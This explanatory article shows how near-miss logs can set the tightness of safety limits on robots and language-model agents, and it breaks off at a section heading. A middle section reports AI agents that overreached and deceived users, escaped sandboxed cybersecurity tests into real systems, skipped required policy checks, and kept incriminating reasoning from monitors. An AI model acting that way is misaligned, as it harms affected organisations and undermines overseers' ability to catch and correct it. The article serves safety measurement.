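# Using near-miss distributions to set how tight AI safety constraints should be

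## Limits, margins and near misses

Developers put limits on AI systems to prevent them from causing harm. A delivery robot stops when a person comes within a set distance. A customer-service agent (a language model that can act through software tools) may cancel a flight only if the customer booked it in the past 24 hours. Other systems have a spending budget or a classifier that blocks any request scoring above a threshold. Someone has to choose each of these values. It is hard to check afterward whether they chose well, because serious accidents are so rare that a system can run for months without one even if its limit is useless.

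Close calls are much more common than accidents, so a log of how often a system comes close to an accident, and how close, can provide evidence about a limit before anyone gets hurt.

### One robot's log

Suppose a delivery robot made 10,000 trips without touching anyone. Its operator ran a minimum-distance limit in shadow mode, recording when the limit would have acted without letting it act. The log holds one number per trip, the robot's smallest clearance from a person. That clearance was under 0.80 m on 400 trips, including 33 under 0.50 m, of which 9 were under 0.35 m.

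| Smallest clearance on the trip (invented data) | Trips | Per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.35 m | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.35 m to under 0.50 m | 24 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 m to under 0.80 m | 367 | 36.7 |
| 0.80 m or more | 9,600 | 960 |

A **limit** is the value or rule at which a constraint acts, by stopping, blocking, penalizing or alerting. The **harm boundary** is the point beyond the limit at which real damage occurs. For the robot, that point is contact, where clearance is zero. The **margin** is the distance between what the system did and a stated limit or harm boundary, positive on the safe side. A margin means little unless its reference point is given, because the same trip has a different margin to each one. For example, a trip whose closest pass was 0.42 m has a margin of 0.42 m to the harm boundary, 0.07 m to a limit at 0.35 m, and −0.38 m to a limit at 0.80 m.

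A **near miss** is an episode that caused no harm but came within a stated margin of it. Aviation shows why the margin has to be stated. *Safety, Accident, and Hazard Reports* (2015), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft came within 500 feet of each other and might have collided, or any event that a crew member reports as a collision hazard. The second criterion depends on whether crew members report the event. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close-proximity encounter and a public database of such encounters, in its report *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*.

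Distance also doesn't show who avoided the collision. The table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* separates cases where only chance prevented a collision (typically under 100 feet of separation) from cases where a pilot's action probably did (usually under 500 feet). In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) filmed delivery robots at ten sites on a university campus and graded each encounter by post-encroachment time, the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. Encounters tended to be more severe when the robot crossed a person's intended path, and it was often the person who swerved or stopped. The researchers also recorded who entered the conflict zone first and what evasive action followed, according to Northern Arizona University's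 *Got robot delivery?*. The invented log records neither, so some of its large clearances may be due to pedestrians swerving or stopping.

**Exposure** is the number of opportunities for trouble, such as trips, tool calls or encounters. Dividing event counts by exposure gives the **near-miss distribution**, which shows how often each size of margin occurs per unit of exposure, as in the right-hand column of the table. For example, the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) counted 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings at Reagan National Airport in Washington between October 2021 and December 2024. In that time, airplanes and helicopters had 15,214 loose encounters, coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and 85 tight ones, coming within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about 161 loose encounters and 0.9 tight ones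 per 10,000 flights. With encounters as the exposure instead, about one loose encounter in 180 became a tight one. Both rates are correct, but if more helicopters flew, the per-flight rate would rise even if every pilot flew exactly as before, while the per-encounter rate might not change.

Many limits on language-model agents are rules with no distance to measure. For these, a near miss is an episode in which the agent skipped a required check but got the right result by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says it was made that morning. The agent cancels without looking up the date. If the customer told the truth, the result is the same as if the agent had checked, so a test that compares only final outcomes passes the agent.

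To find such cases, the researchers took every call that changed a record and replayed the code that checks the relevant rule to see which look-up the rule required. They then searched the earlier conversation for that look-up or an equivalent one, and counted the call as a near miss if they found none. Across several models on a set of simulated airline tasks, 8–17% of the runs that changed a record contained a near miss, even though the final outcome was right. Because the agent either did the look-up or did not, a log of rule-based near misses gives a rate for each rule rather than a curve.

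### Three settings for the same limit

Suppose the operator now has to choose where the robot's limit should go (the figures remain invented).

At 0.05 m, the limit would act in fewer than one trip in 10,000, since no trip in the log came that close. It would also act too late for the robot to stop. The robots that Gehrke and colleagues studied travel at four miles per hour, and a robot approaching someone at that speed covers 5 cm in about 0.03 seconds. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem formally in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. The states that satisfy every safety constraint form the admissible set, but from some states near its edge, every available action leads outside. To guarantee safety, a limit must therefore keep the system inside a smaller set, where at least one safe action remains.

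A limit at 0.05 m is an **inert limit**, meaning the operator could move or remove it without changing the robot's behavior or allowing any harm it now prevents.

At 0.80 m, the limit would act on 400 trips, an **intervention rate** (the share of episodes in which the limit acts) of 4%. The robot didn't touch anyone on those trips, and on 367 of them it never came closer than half a meter. Most of the stops would interrupt the robot while it was passing someone normally. This makes it a **behavior-shaping limit**, one that changes what the system does in ordinary episodes where no harm was likely.

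At 0.35 m, the limit would act on 9 trips, or 0.09%. All 9 also ended without contact, so there is no proof in the log that the limit would have prevented anything. But 0.35 m is roughly half a walking step, and a pedestrian who moved toward the robot could have closed that gap. If the robot can still stop in that distance, the limit would act rarely, and mostly when there was a risk of collision.

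### What the two extremes cost

The main danger of an inert limit is that people count it as protection and plan around it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 feet. The NTSB estimated that a helicopter at that height over the river's eastern shore would have had about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airplane on the normal descent to runway 33, and less if it strayed from the shore. Yet some helicopter operators took the published altitudes to mean that the route kept them separated from airplanes, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

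Pilots flew by reference to the ceiling, though at times above it, so it was not strictly inert, but it offered very little protection against collision. The airliner's collision-avoidance system is a clearer example of an inert safeguard. On descent it stops issuing escape instructions below 900 feet above the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet, where that protection was unavailable. Data on repeated close encounters were available before the crash, but the NTSB found that the FAA had neither analyzed them sufficiently nor acted in time.

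*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes a software example, a coding agent whose policy checker gave permission to proceed when the checker itself failed. The design appeared to have three layers of defense, but the two later guards didn't block the action because the checker never reported a failure to them.

A limit can also have no effect because another safeguard already prevents the same errors. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested gates that check an agent's proposed action against the database before allowing a change. The gates helped where the tools would carry out any well-formed request, but added little where the tools already checked their own preconditions. A redundant gate does no harm by itself, but it would be a mistake to credit it with the safety record.

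A limit that shapes behavior reduces performance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small demonstration with Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns a safety filter alongside the controller it protects. The researchers removed a training term that discourages the filter from interfering more than necessary. On a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, the filter was still good, but control performance got weaker because the restriction, though valid, was tighter than it needed to be.

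*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on a language-model agent's tool calls. The researchers replayed these checks over runs in which the agent had completed its task without them. The checks would have refused 43 calls on airline tasks and 66 on retail tasks. A strong language model, shown the full policy and context, judged that 21 of the airline calls and 36 of the retail calls were permitted, which is 52% of the total. That is a high rate of mistaken refusals, though the judge may be wrong in places. The other refusals may have been correct even though the runs succeeded, because an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule. In one comparison with 456 simulations per condition, the checks reduced violations from 188 to 40 without reducing the agent's activity.

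A limit that works by alerting someone takes up that person's attention. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI practice, warns that poorly calibrated monitoring of agents may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

A less obvious drawback of tightening a limit is that the operator can learn less from the log about whether the limit needs to be that tight. Suppose the operator enforces the 0.80 m limit and the robot learns to keep its distance. After another 10,000 trips, the log shows almost no clearances below 0.80 m. That might mean that the limit is preventing a steady stream of dangerous passes, or that it is preventing 367 harmless ones and a handful of others. The operator can't tell which from the new log, because enforcement has removed the 9 closest passes along with everything else under 0.80 m. Pedestrians may also adjust, for instance by stepping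 in front of a robot they know will stop.

### Limits that should sit idle, and limits that should steer

Not every limit belongs between the extremes, because some are last resorts. A switch that cuts the robot's motors if its bumper touches something may go years without being triggered, and that is no reason to remove it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the torque limit on a robot arm as a case where exceeding the value even once can cause irreversible damage. An arm whose movements are well planned might never get near that limit. A last-resort limit differs from an inert one if it would work in time when needed, which can't be determined from a log in which it was never triggered.

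Other limits are meant to shape ordinary behavior. Gehrke and colleagues also surveyed people on the campus about sharing paths with robots. Those who had previously changed their route because of a robot were less comfortable having to dodge an oncoming one. A university could reasonably decide that its robots should give people 0.80 m of room whether or not anyone is in danger. The 400 interventions would then be the purpose of the limit. Disagreements over whether a limit is too tight are sometimes about what counts as harm. If startling a pedestrian counts, the harm boundary is no longer at zero clearance, and some of the 367 passes classed as harmless did cause harm.

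"Neither inert nor behavior-shaping" is a sensible goal for a limit meant to prevent a specific harm with little disruption to ordinary work. Whoever sets a limit should write down its purpose before anyone looks at the log.

### Run-time limits and training limits

The robot's limit so far is a **run-time limit**, which checks behavior during operation and intervenes when needed. Such a limit is often a filter between the AI system and the machine that either allows an action or substitutes a safer one. Kushwaha and colleagues write a minimum-distance rule as dist(*s*ₜ) ≥ *d*_safe, where *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*. The rule must hold at every step, so a single breach is a violation.

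A **training limit** works differently. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The usual way to add safety is to attach a cost to unwanted events and cap the expected total:

maximize *J*(π) subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*

Here *J*(π) is the expected reward of policy π, *J*_c(π) is its expected cumulative cost and *d* is the budget. A common training method subtracts the cost, times a multiplier λ, from the reward. The method raises λ when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below it. The final value of λ is related to the limit's shadow price, which is how much performance would improve if the limit were slightly looser.

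The same log gives different results under a training budget and a run-time limit. Suppose each trip with a clearance under 0.80 m counts as 1, and the training budget allows an average of 0.04 per trip. The invented robot's 400 close trips in 10,000 average exactly 0.04, so on this log it just meets the budget. Under a run-time limit at 0.80 m, each of those 400 trips could trigger a stop. The budget also ignores how close each pass was. Four hundred trips at 0.79 m count the same as 400 trips at 0.02 m, unless the designer gives closer passes more weight.

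A training limit leaves no interventions to count. It changes the policy itself, so the close passes it prevents never happen. If a robot trained under a strict budget has only a few near misses, the budget may have caused that or may have had no effect. To find out, researchers need to compare it with a robot trained without the budget.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of limit by running a filter during training. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents under various arrangements and tested them with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter always risks making the agent depend on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that this dependence is not a problem as long as the filter stays on in use. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained without its filter received less reward when run with it, because the policy had not adapted to the filter's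 corrections. Safety also fell slightly.

This matters particularly for shadow mode. If an agent has learned to rely on a filter, switching that filter to record-only fills the log with close passes from a system that nobody intends to deploy. The log should therefore list which limits were active during training and which were active on the trips.

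## Deciding what to measure and keeping the log

The measure in a near-miss log should get worse as the system gets closer to causing harm. Smallest clearance doesn't fully meet this requirement for the delivery robot because it leaves out speed and direction. A robot passing 0.40 m from a standing person may be less likely to hit them than one driving straight at them from 2 m away.

Traffic researchers have the same problem, because they want to know whether a junction is dangerous before enough people have crashed there to prove it. They use **surrogate safety measures**, quantities they can calculate from ordinary traffic, in place of crash counts.

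### Limits with a number

**Time to collision** is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. The traffic researcher John Hayward introduced it in 1972, according to Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*. When one vehicle is directly behind another, the formula is:

time to collision = gap between them ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

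A robot 2 m from a standing person and moving toward them at 1.8 m/s (about four miles per hour) has a time to collision of 1.1 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review by Salah, Li and Wang (2026), lists 1.5 seconds as a common danger threshold for cars.

A system can calculate time to collision during an encounter, so a run-time limit can use it. But the calculation assumes that neither party will brake, speed up or turn, and the simple formula also assumes that both are moving along one line. Newer versions predict where the outlines of both road users will be and find when they first overlap, so they also work for crossings and turns. Salah and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the simple version differed from the fuller one by roughly 20%, even when the predicted collision was less than 1.5 seconds away.

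**Post-encroachment time** is the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. It requires no prediction, and small errors in the recorded paths have little effect on it. But it can't be calculated until the second party arrives, so a limit based on it can't prevent a collision in the same encounter. It is also undefined if the second party never arrives, for example because the robot braked in time.

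The three invented trips below show how much the choice matters. On trip C, the person moves at 1.4 m/s and the robot at 1.8 m/s, their paths cross at right angles, and the calculation treats both as points.

| Trip (invented data) | Smallest clearance | Shortest time to collision | Post-encroachment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: robot passes beside a standing person | 0.40 m | None, as the robot's path misses the person | None |
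| B: robot drives at a standing person, brakes from 2 m away and stops | 1.2 m | 1.1 s | None, as the robot never reaches the spot |
| C: robot crosses a walker's path one second behind them | 1.1 m | None, as they would not collide | 1.0 s |

An operator who counts clearances under 0.80 m would record only trip A. One who counts times to collision under 1.5 seconds would record only trip B, and one who counts post-encroachment times under 1.5 seconds would record only trip C. The log of 10,000 trips contains only clearances, so any trips like B and C are among the 9,600 that look uneventful.

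None of these measures indicates how bad a collision would be. Antonsson quotes earlier researchers who made this criticism. One noted that the shortest time to collision is zero whether a driver nudges the car in front or hits it at 70 miles per hour. Another found that severe conflicts have a short time to collision, but so do some that aren't severe. Antonsson's company has an interest in the argument because it sells a rival measure that combines distance with relative speed, but the researchers made their criticisms independently. The problem is minor for robots that all travel at walking pace, but it would be serious in a log that mixed sidewalk robots with delivery vans.

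Time to collision also ignores road users who aren't on a collision path yet. Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, propose measuring escape routes instead, meaning the paths a vehicle could still take over the next few seconds without hitting anyone. Each road user gets a score for how many of those routes they remove:

score = (routes if that road user were absent − routes now) ÷ routes on an empty road

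Suppose a robot has 100 routes on an empty sidewalk, 40 with everyone present, and 70 with everyone except one cyclist. The cyclist's score is (70 − 40) ÷ 100, or 0.30. Across 4,810 simulated scenarios, this score left an average of 3.69 seconds to prevent an accident, compared with 0.83 seconds for time to collision. The researchers designed the scenarios to be dangerous and were testing their own measure, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. When they scored a dataset of real driving, more than 90% of the values were 0.02 or lower, with a long tail of higher ones.

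If the log keeps the positions and speeds of both parties, the operator can calculate any of these measures later and doesn't have to commit to one now. The log should always include the quantity that the limit uses, because otherwise the operator can't tell how often the limit would be triggered.

### One worst value per encounter

A robot's sensors might take ten readings a second, but the log keeps only the smallest clearance from each encounter, because readings from the same encounter aren't separate opportunities for harm.

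Suppose that 32 of the 33 trips under 0.50 m were ordinary passes, each with three readings below that distance. On the other trip, the robot waited beside someone at a crossing for a minute, which produced 600 of the 696 readings under 0.50 m, or 86%. Someone counting readings would conclude that the robot's main problem was waiting at crossings. Keeping only the worst value from each encounter gives every encounter the same weight. It also suits the statistical methods that extrapolate from near misses to harm, which work best when the values are roughly independent.

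Ideally, the log would keep one value per encounter rather than one per trip. If the robot passed two people closely on the same trip, the invented log shows only the closer pass. It also counts a trip along an empty street as the same exposure as a trip through a crowd.

A single worst value loses information. Salah and colleagues describe risk in terms of exposure, how imminent a collision is, how severe it could be, and how long the danger lasts. The smallest clearance covers only imminence. Some traffic studies also add up how long the time to collision stayed below a threshold. An operator can similarly add columns for the robot's speed at the closest point and the time it spent beyond the limit.

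The worst value is also the one most likely to be a sensor error. If the readings during the one-minute wait had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the lowest of the 600 readings would typically be about 9 cm too low. A robot that was really 0.42 m away would appear in the log at 0.33 m, among the closest passes. Tracking software makes this worse because it sometimes loses people and vehicles or confuses one with another. Salah and colleagues note that these failures tend to cluster where paths conflict, which is where the near misses are.

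Smoothing the readings helps, but some smoothing methods use later readings, which a live limit wouldn't have. For each encounter, the log should therefore hold both a smoothed value, which is the better estimate of how close the robot came, and an unsmoothed or live-filtered value, which determines whether the limit would have acted.

### Rules without a number

A rule such as "cancel only within 24 hours of booking" has no distance to record. The near-miss method of Rabinovich and colleagues replays a rule's check and searches the earlier conversation for the look-up the check needs. It gets its checks from ToolGuard, an existing system for enforcing company policies on AI agents. Before any conversation, a language model matches each rule to the tools it governs and writes a short program, called a guard, to check the rule. The guard for cancellations looks up the reservation and checks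 whether the customer made it less than 24 hours ago. If the final records are wrong, the conversation counts as an ordinary failure, not a near miss.

The search is the hardest part to get right, because an agent can often find the same fact in several ways. For example, a list of all the customer's reservations would also contain the booking date, but the customer's own statement of the date doesn't count. The researchers had language models write the search code and compared the results with about 400 conversations that a researcher had labeled by hand. The labels gave a near-miss rate of 7% for each of the two agents. Code written by Claude-Sonnet4 matched the labels completely. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex also found every real near miss, but it added so many false ones that the measured rates rose to 17% and 20%. Switching from the first detector to the second could therefore more than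 double the measured rate without any change in the agents.

The main experiment used 50 airline customer-service tasks. Each of six models attempted every task four times, which gave 200 simulated conversations per model.

| Model | Conversations with a state-changing call (of 200) | Policy violations, share of all conversations | Near misses, share of all conversations | Near misses, share of those with a state-changing call |
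|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 98 | 12.0% | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet4 | 116 | 22.0% | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 85 | 20.5% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 18.2% | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 20.7% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 19.5% | 7.0% | 14.4% |

The last column is the more useful rate, because an agent that changes nothing can't make this kind of mistake. The choice of exposure also affects how the models compare. Claude-Sonnet4 and Kimi-K2.5 had near misses in the same share of all conversations, but Kimi-K2.5 made changes in fewer of them, so its rate per opportunity was higher.

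Even the better denominator can mislead. Qwen2.5-72b has the lowest rate in the last column, but it made changes in far more conversations than any other model. The researchers found that it was too accommodating to customers, making changes the task didn't require or the policy prohibited. Those extra calls increase the denominator and make the model look more careful than it is. It also failed more tasks than any other model.

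The researchers found no clear relationship between near misses and actual violations across the six models, though six are too few to rule one out. GPT5-chat violated the policy least often but had the most near misses. An operator should log both and shouldn't assume that an agent with few near misses also breaks few rules.

The near misses were concentrated in a few rules. Agents most often failed to check that a new flight was available before moving a passenger onto it. A breakdown by rule is more useful to an operator than the overall rate because it shows which rule needs attention.

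The method has some gaps. It checks whether the agent made the look-up but not whether it used the result, so an agent that retrieved the booking date and ignored it would pass. It doesn't cover rules about what an agent may disclose or when it must ask the customer to confirm. It also assumes the agent has the tools to check, and the researchers had to add two look-up tools that the airline tasks lacked. The rates are for agents working without active guards, and an agent might check more or less with the guards on.

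### Grading how serious an incident was

An agent can also exceed its instructions in a way that no rule covers. Such an incident has no distance to measure and no skipped check to find, so the usual approach is to grade its severity.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, catalogues 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR grades each case on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active human investigation or shutdown. A language model then scores the incidents within each tier.

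Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

These counts can't give a rate, because nobody counted the tasks on which nothing went wrong. They also depend on what was selected and published. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests, where its staff chose the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published about its own systems. Companies shared the other two anonymously. A developer that published less would have fewer entries, regardless of how its models behaved.

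OpenAI avoided that problem by comparing two models on the same set of tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the security company NeuralTrust, which quotes the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

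In a simulation like this, the agent's tool calls don't reach live systems, so a severe mistake does no damage. It is still unclear how well the results match real use. When OpenAI tested the approach on its chat models, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to AI Brief (2026). If the prediction was 10 incidents per 100,000 conversations, an error of that size would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15.

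The halving is also hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because luck could explain part of a drop from 20 flags to 10 but not of one from 2,000 to 1,000. The number of flags can also fall because the monitor caught less, rather than because the model misbehaved less. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. Astra also stayed within its authorized scope better in other tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

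Grades rank incidents by severity, but they don't measure how much worse one grade is than another. Suppose that, over the same number of tasks, agent A had 12 incidents at grade 2 and agent B had 4 at grade 3 (invented figures). Adding up the grades gives 24 for A and 12 for B, so A looks worse. If the four grades instead count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, A scores 120 and B scores 400, so B looks worse. Both scoring systems keep the grades in the same order, so the order alone can't settle which agent is worse.

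An operator can still compare how often each agent reached a given grade or higher. In this example, A had more incidents at grade 2 or above, and B had more at grade 3 or above. But the operator can't tell from a grade how much further the agent would have had to go to cause real damage, as they can from a clearance of 0.35 m.

### Shadow mode and interventions

The best time to collect near misses is while the limit is still in shadow mode, before it takes effect. The replay method of Rabinovich and colleagues is similar. Although ToolGuard can block an agent's calls during a conversation, they ran its guards only on finished conversations.

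Enforcing a limit cuts off the tail of the near-miss distribution. With a 0.50 m limit, the robot would stop on all 33 trips in the invented log that came closer than that, and many of those trips would end with a clearance near 0.50 m. If the log records only final clearances, the operator can't distinguish these stops from ordinary passes or tell whether the limit had any effect. If it also records each stop, the operator knows that 33 trips were heading below 0.50 m, but not how far below.

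Each intervention therefore needs its own entry, with the reading that triggered it, the robot's speed, the action the robot was about to take and what happened next. The entry should also give the reason for the intervention, because a stop caused by a pedestrian shouldn't be counted the same way as one caused by a dirty sensor. Developers testing self-driving cars in California face a similar problem with disengagements, which they must report whenever the test driver takes over or the automated system switches off. Antonsson argues that disengagements per mile are a poor measure of safety, because drivers take over for many reasons and use their own judgment about when to do so.

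Shadow mode only approximates enforcement, because an enforced limit changes what happens after its first intervention. If the shadow log shows five triggers on one trip, the robot might have stopped at the first under enforcement and never reached the situations that caused the other four. The number of trips with at least one trigger is therefore more reliable than the total number of triggers.

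Leaving a limit unenforced is also unsafe if crossing it could cause serious harm. One solution is to enforce a looser limit and run a tighter one in shadow mode. With stops enforced at 0.35 m and a 0.80 m limit in shadow mode, the robot would stop on the 9 closest trips, and the log would keep exact clearances for the other 391.

The operator could also enforce the limit on most trips and leave it in shadow mode on a random few. This works better for common events than for rare ones. If 5% of the 10,000 trips ran in shadow mode, the operator could expect about 20 trips with a clearance under 0.80 m, one or two under 0.50 m, and probably none under 0.35 m. That would be enough to estimate how often a 0.80 m limit acts, but not to learn much about the closest passes.

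### Exposure counts and missing episodes

A log must also include the episodes in which nothing happened, because without them there is no exposure count. Making sure that the log includes every relevant episode is harder than it sounds, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows. In July 2026, the company reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the real internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organization.

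These were real intrusions, but counting them raises the same problems as counting near misses. The rate across the 141,006 runs is 4.3 per 100,000 if we count the six runs involved, or 2.1 per 100,000 if we count the three incidents. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same test and affected the same organization, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

The set of 141,006 was incomplete. Anthropic later explained that, to disclose the incidents quickly, it had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set that also had internet access. The company discovered this in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the gap had also hidden how long the problem had existed.

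Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is fairly strong evidence that the company had found the worst cases, provided the first scan didn't filter any out. But 481 million would be a poor exposure count. The four incidents involved seven runs, or 1.5 per 100 million transcripts. That is almost 3,000 times lower than the July rate, even though the company now knew of more incidents. The rate fell because the search added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which probably offered little or no opportunity for this kind of intrusion. A better denominator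 would be the number of runs in which the model could reach the internet. The result also doesn't show how many milder cases there were, and a near-miss distribution has to include those.

Operators can't rely on other people to report what their logs miss. When Anthropic contacted the affected organizations, the two it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Automated monitors can miss incidents too. Anthropic tested several kinds on the three original incidents, and its new offline monitors, which rely on a model's written reasoning, would have missed one. A log should therefore record an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning.

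An operator may not discover an incident until long after it happens. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two incidents involving its agents, both of which it graded "critical", until months later. Delays like this make recent months look safer than they were. If each log entry includes the dates of the incident and its discovery, the operator can estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been found.

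### Versions of the model, the limit and the detector

Each entry should also identify the model version. Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. A log that combined equal numbers of runs from Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would give a rate of about 55%, which is wrong for both. If the company gradually moved users to the newer model, the combined rate would fall every month even though neither model had changed.

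For the same reason, the log needs to record the version and setting of the limit, and the version of the software or grading instructions used to identify near misses. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable.

Keeping the original recordings lets an operator correct for such changes. Anthropic could revise its incident count because it still had the transcripts. A robot operator who has kept positions and speeds can recalculate old trips under a new measure or a new limit, as long as the old limit was never triggered on those trips. When a detector changes, running the old and new versions on the same month of recordings shows how much of any shift in the near-miss rate is due to the detector.

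## Telling whether a limit is inert, working or steering behavior

An operator with a good log can tell whether a limit is inert, shapes ordinary behavior, or works as intended by preventing harm with little disruption. The easiest test is to count how often the limit acts. Examining the episodes just inside the limit takes more analysis, and comparing behavior before and after enforcement requires a second log. Moving the limit for a random share of episodes is the hardest test to run and the most convincing.

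### How often the limit acts

In the invented shadow log, the intervention rate ranges from zero for a limit at 0.05 m to 4% for one at 0.80 m. A rate at either extreme is a warning sign, but it isn't conclusive. A limit that never acts may be a last resort, or the robot may have learned to stay clear of it, in which case removing the limit might bring the close passes back. (For a limit used in training, a multiplier that settles at zero is a better sign of inertness.)

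A limit can also act often and still be inert. If the robot's ordinary controller was already braking hard enough on all 33 trips under 0.50 m, a limit at that distance would act 33 times without changing anything. The operator can check this if the log includes the action the robot was about to take.

### Crowding beside the limit

If a system adjusts its behavior to avoid crossing a limit, unusually many episodes should end just on the safe side of it. Economists call this **bunching** and have studied it mostly in tax records, because a tax threshold gives people a reason to keep their income just below it.

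Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used about a million Pakistani tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. At each threshold, the tax rate on a person's entire income went up. For self-employed people, it rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one rupee more meant paying about 7,500 rupees more in tax. To measure how people responded, the researchers had to estimate how many would have reported each income if the threshold didn't exist:

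1. They sorted taxpayers into bands 100 rupees wide and counted the people in each.
2. They set aside the bands near each threshold, where it could have affected the count.
3. They fitted a smooth curve to the other bands and extended it across the gaps.
4. They subtracted the curve's prediction from the actual count in the bands they had set aside.

There were more people just below the thresholds than the curve predicted, and fewer just above. Among self-employed people who didn't report round numbers, the excess below a threshold was 16 to 44 times the number that the curve predicted for a single band.

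The same calculation works for the robot. In the invented shadow log, the number of trips that come closer than a given distance grows by a factor of about 1.5 for every extra 5 cm, from 9 at 0.35 m to 33 at 0.50 m and 400 at 0.80 m. At that rate, about 50 trips should come closer than 0.55 m, and 33 of those come closer than 0.50 m, which leaves about 17 between 0.50 and 0.55 m. The operator then retrains the robot with a 0.50 m limit, runs another 10,000 trips, and finds 90 in that band, 73 more than predicted.

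At most 33 of the extra trips would otherwise have gone under 0.50 m. If conditions were the same, the other 40 or more must be trips on which the robot used to leave more than 0.55 m. So besides widening some close passes, the limit led the robot to pass closer on some trips where it used to leave more room. This could happen if the training penalized clearances under 0.50 m and did not reward extra room, because passing at 0.52 m would then save time without a penalty. If the operator had found 50 trips in the band instead of 90, the 33 passes that the limit is supposed to prevent could have accounted for all the extra trips.

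An operator without a shadow log can fit the curve to the new log, leaving out the distances near the limit, as Kleven and Waseem did with incomes. This is less reliable if the limit has also changed the counts farther away, because the curve is fitted to those counts.

A spike at 0.50 m could also come from rounding. Almost 60% of the self-employed people in the Pakistani data reported their income in whole thousands, and the thresholds were also at round numbers, so some crowding would remain without them. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring the crowding at similar round numbers that weren't thresholds. A robot that rounds its distance readings to the nearest 10 cm would produce spikes at 0.60 and 0.70 m as well as at 0.50 m.

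The crowding may be spread out and may take time to appear. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 1999) examined US tax returns from 1979 to 1994. US thresholds raise the rate only on income above them, so people have less reason to stay below them. The paper found clear bunching only at the first threshold, where people start to owe tax. The bunching formed a hump rather than a spike because people can't control their income exactly. It was much stronger in 1994 than in 1988, which suggests that people adapted slowly to the major tax reform of 1986. So an operator should use a band wide enough to cover the robot's steering error, and should repeat the test after the robot and the pedestrians have had time to adjust.

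### Testing for a jump at the limit

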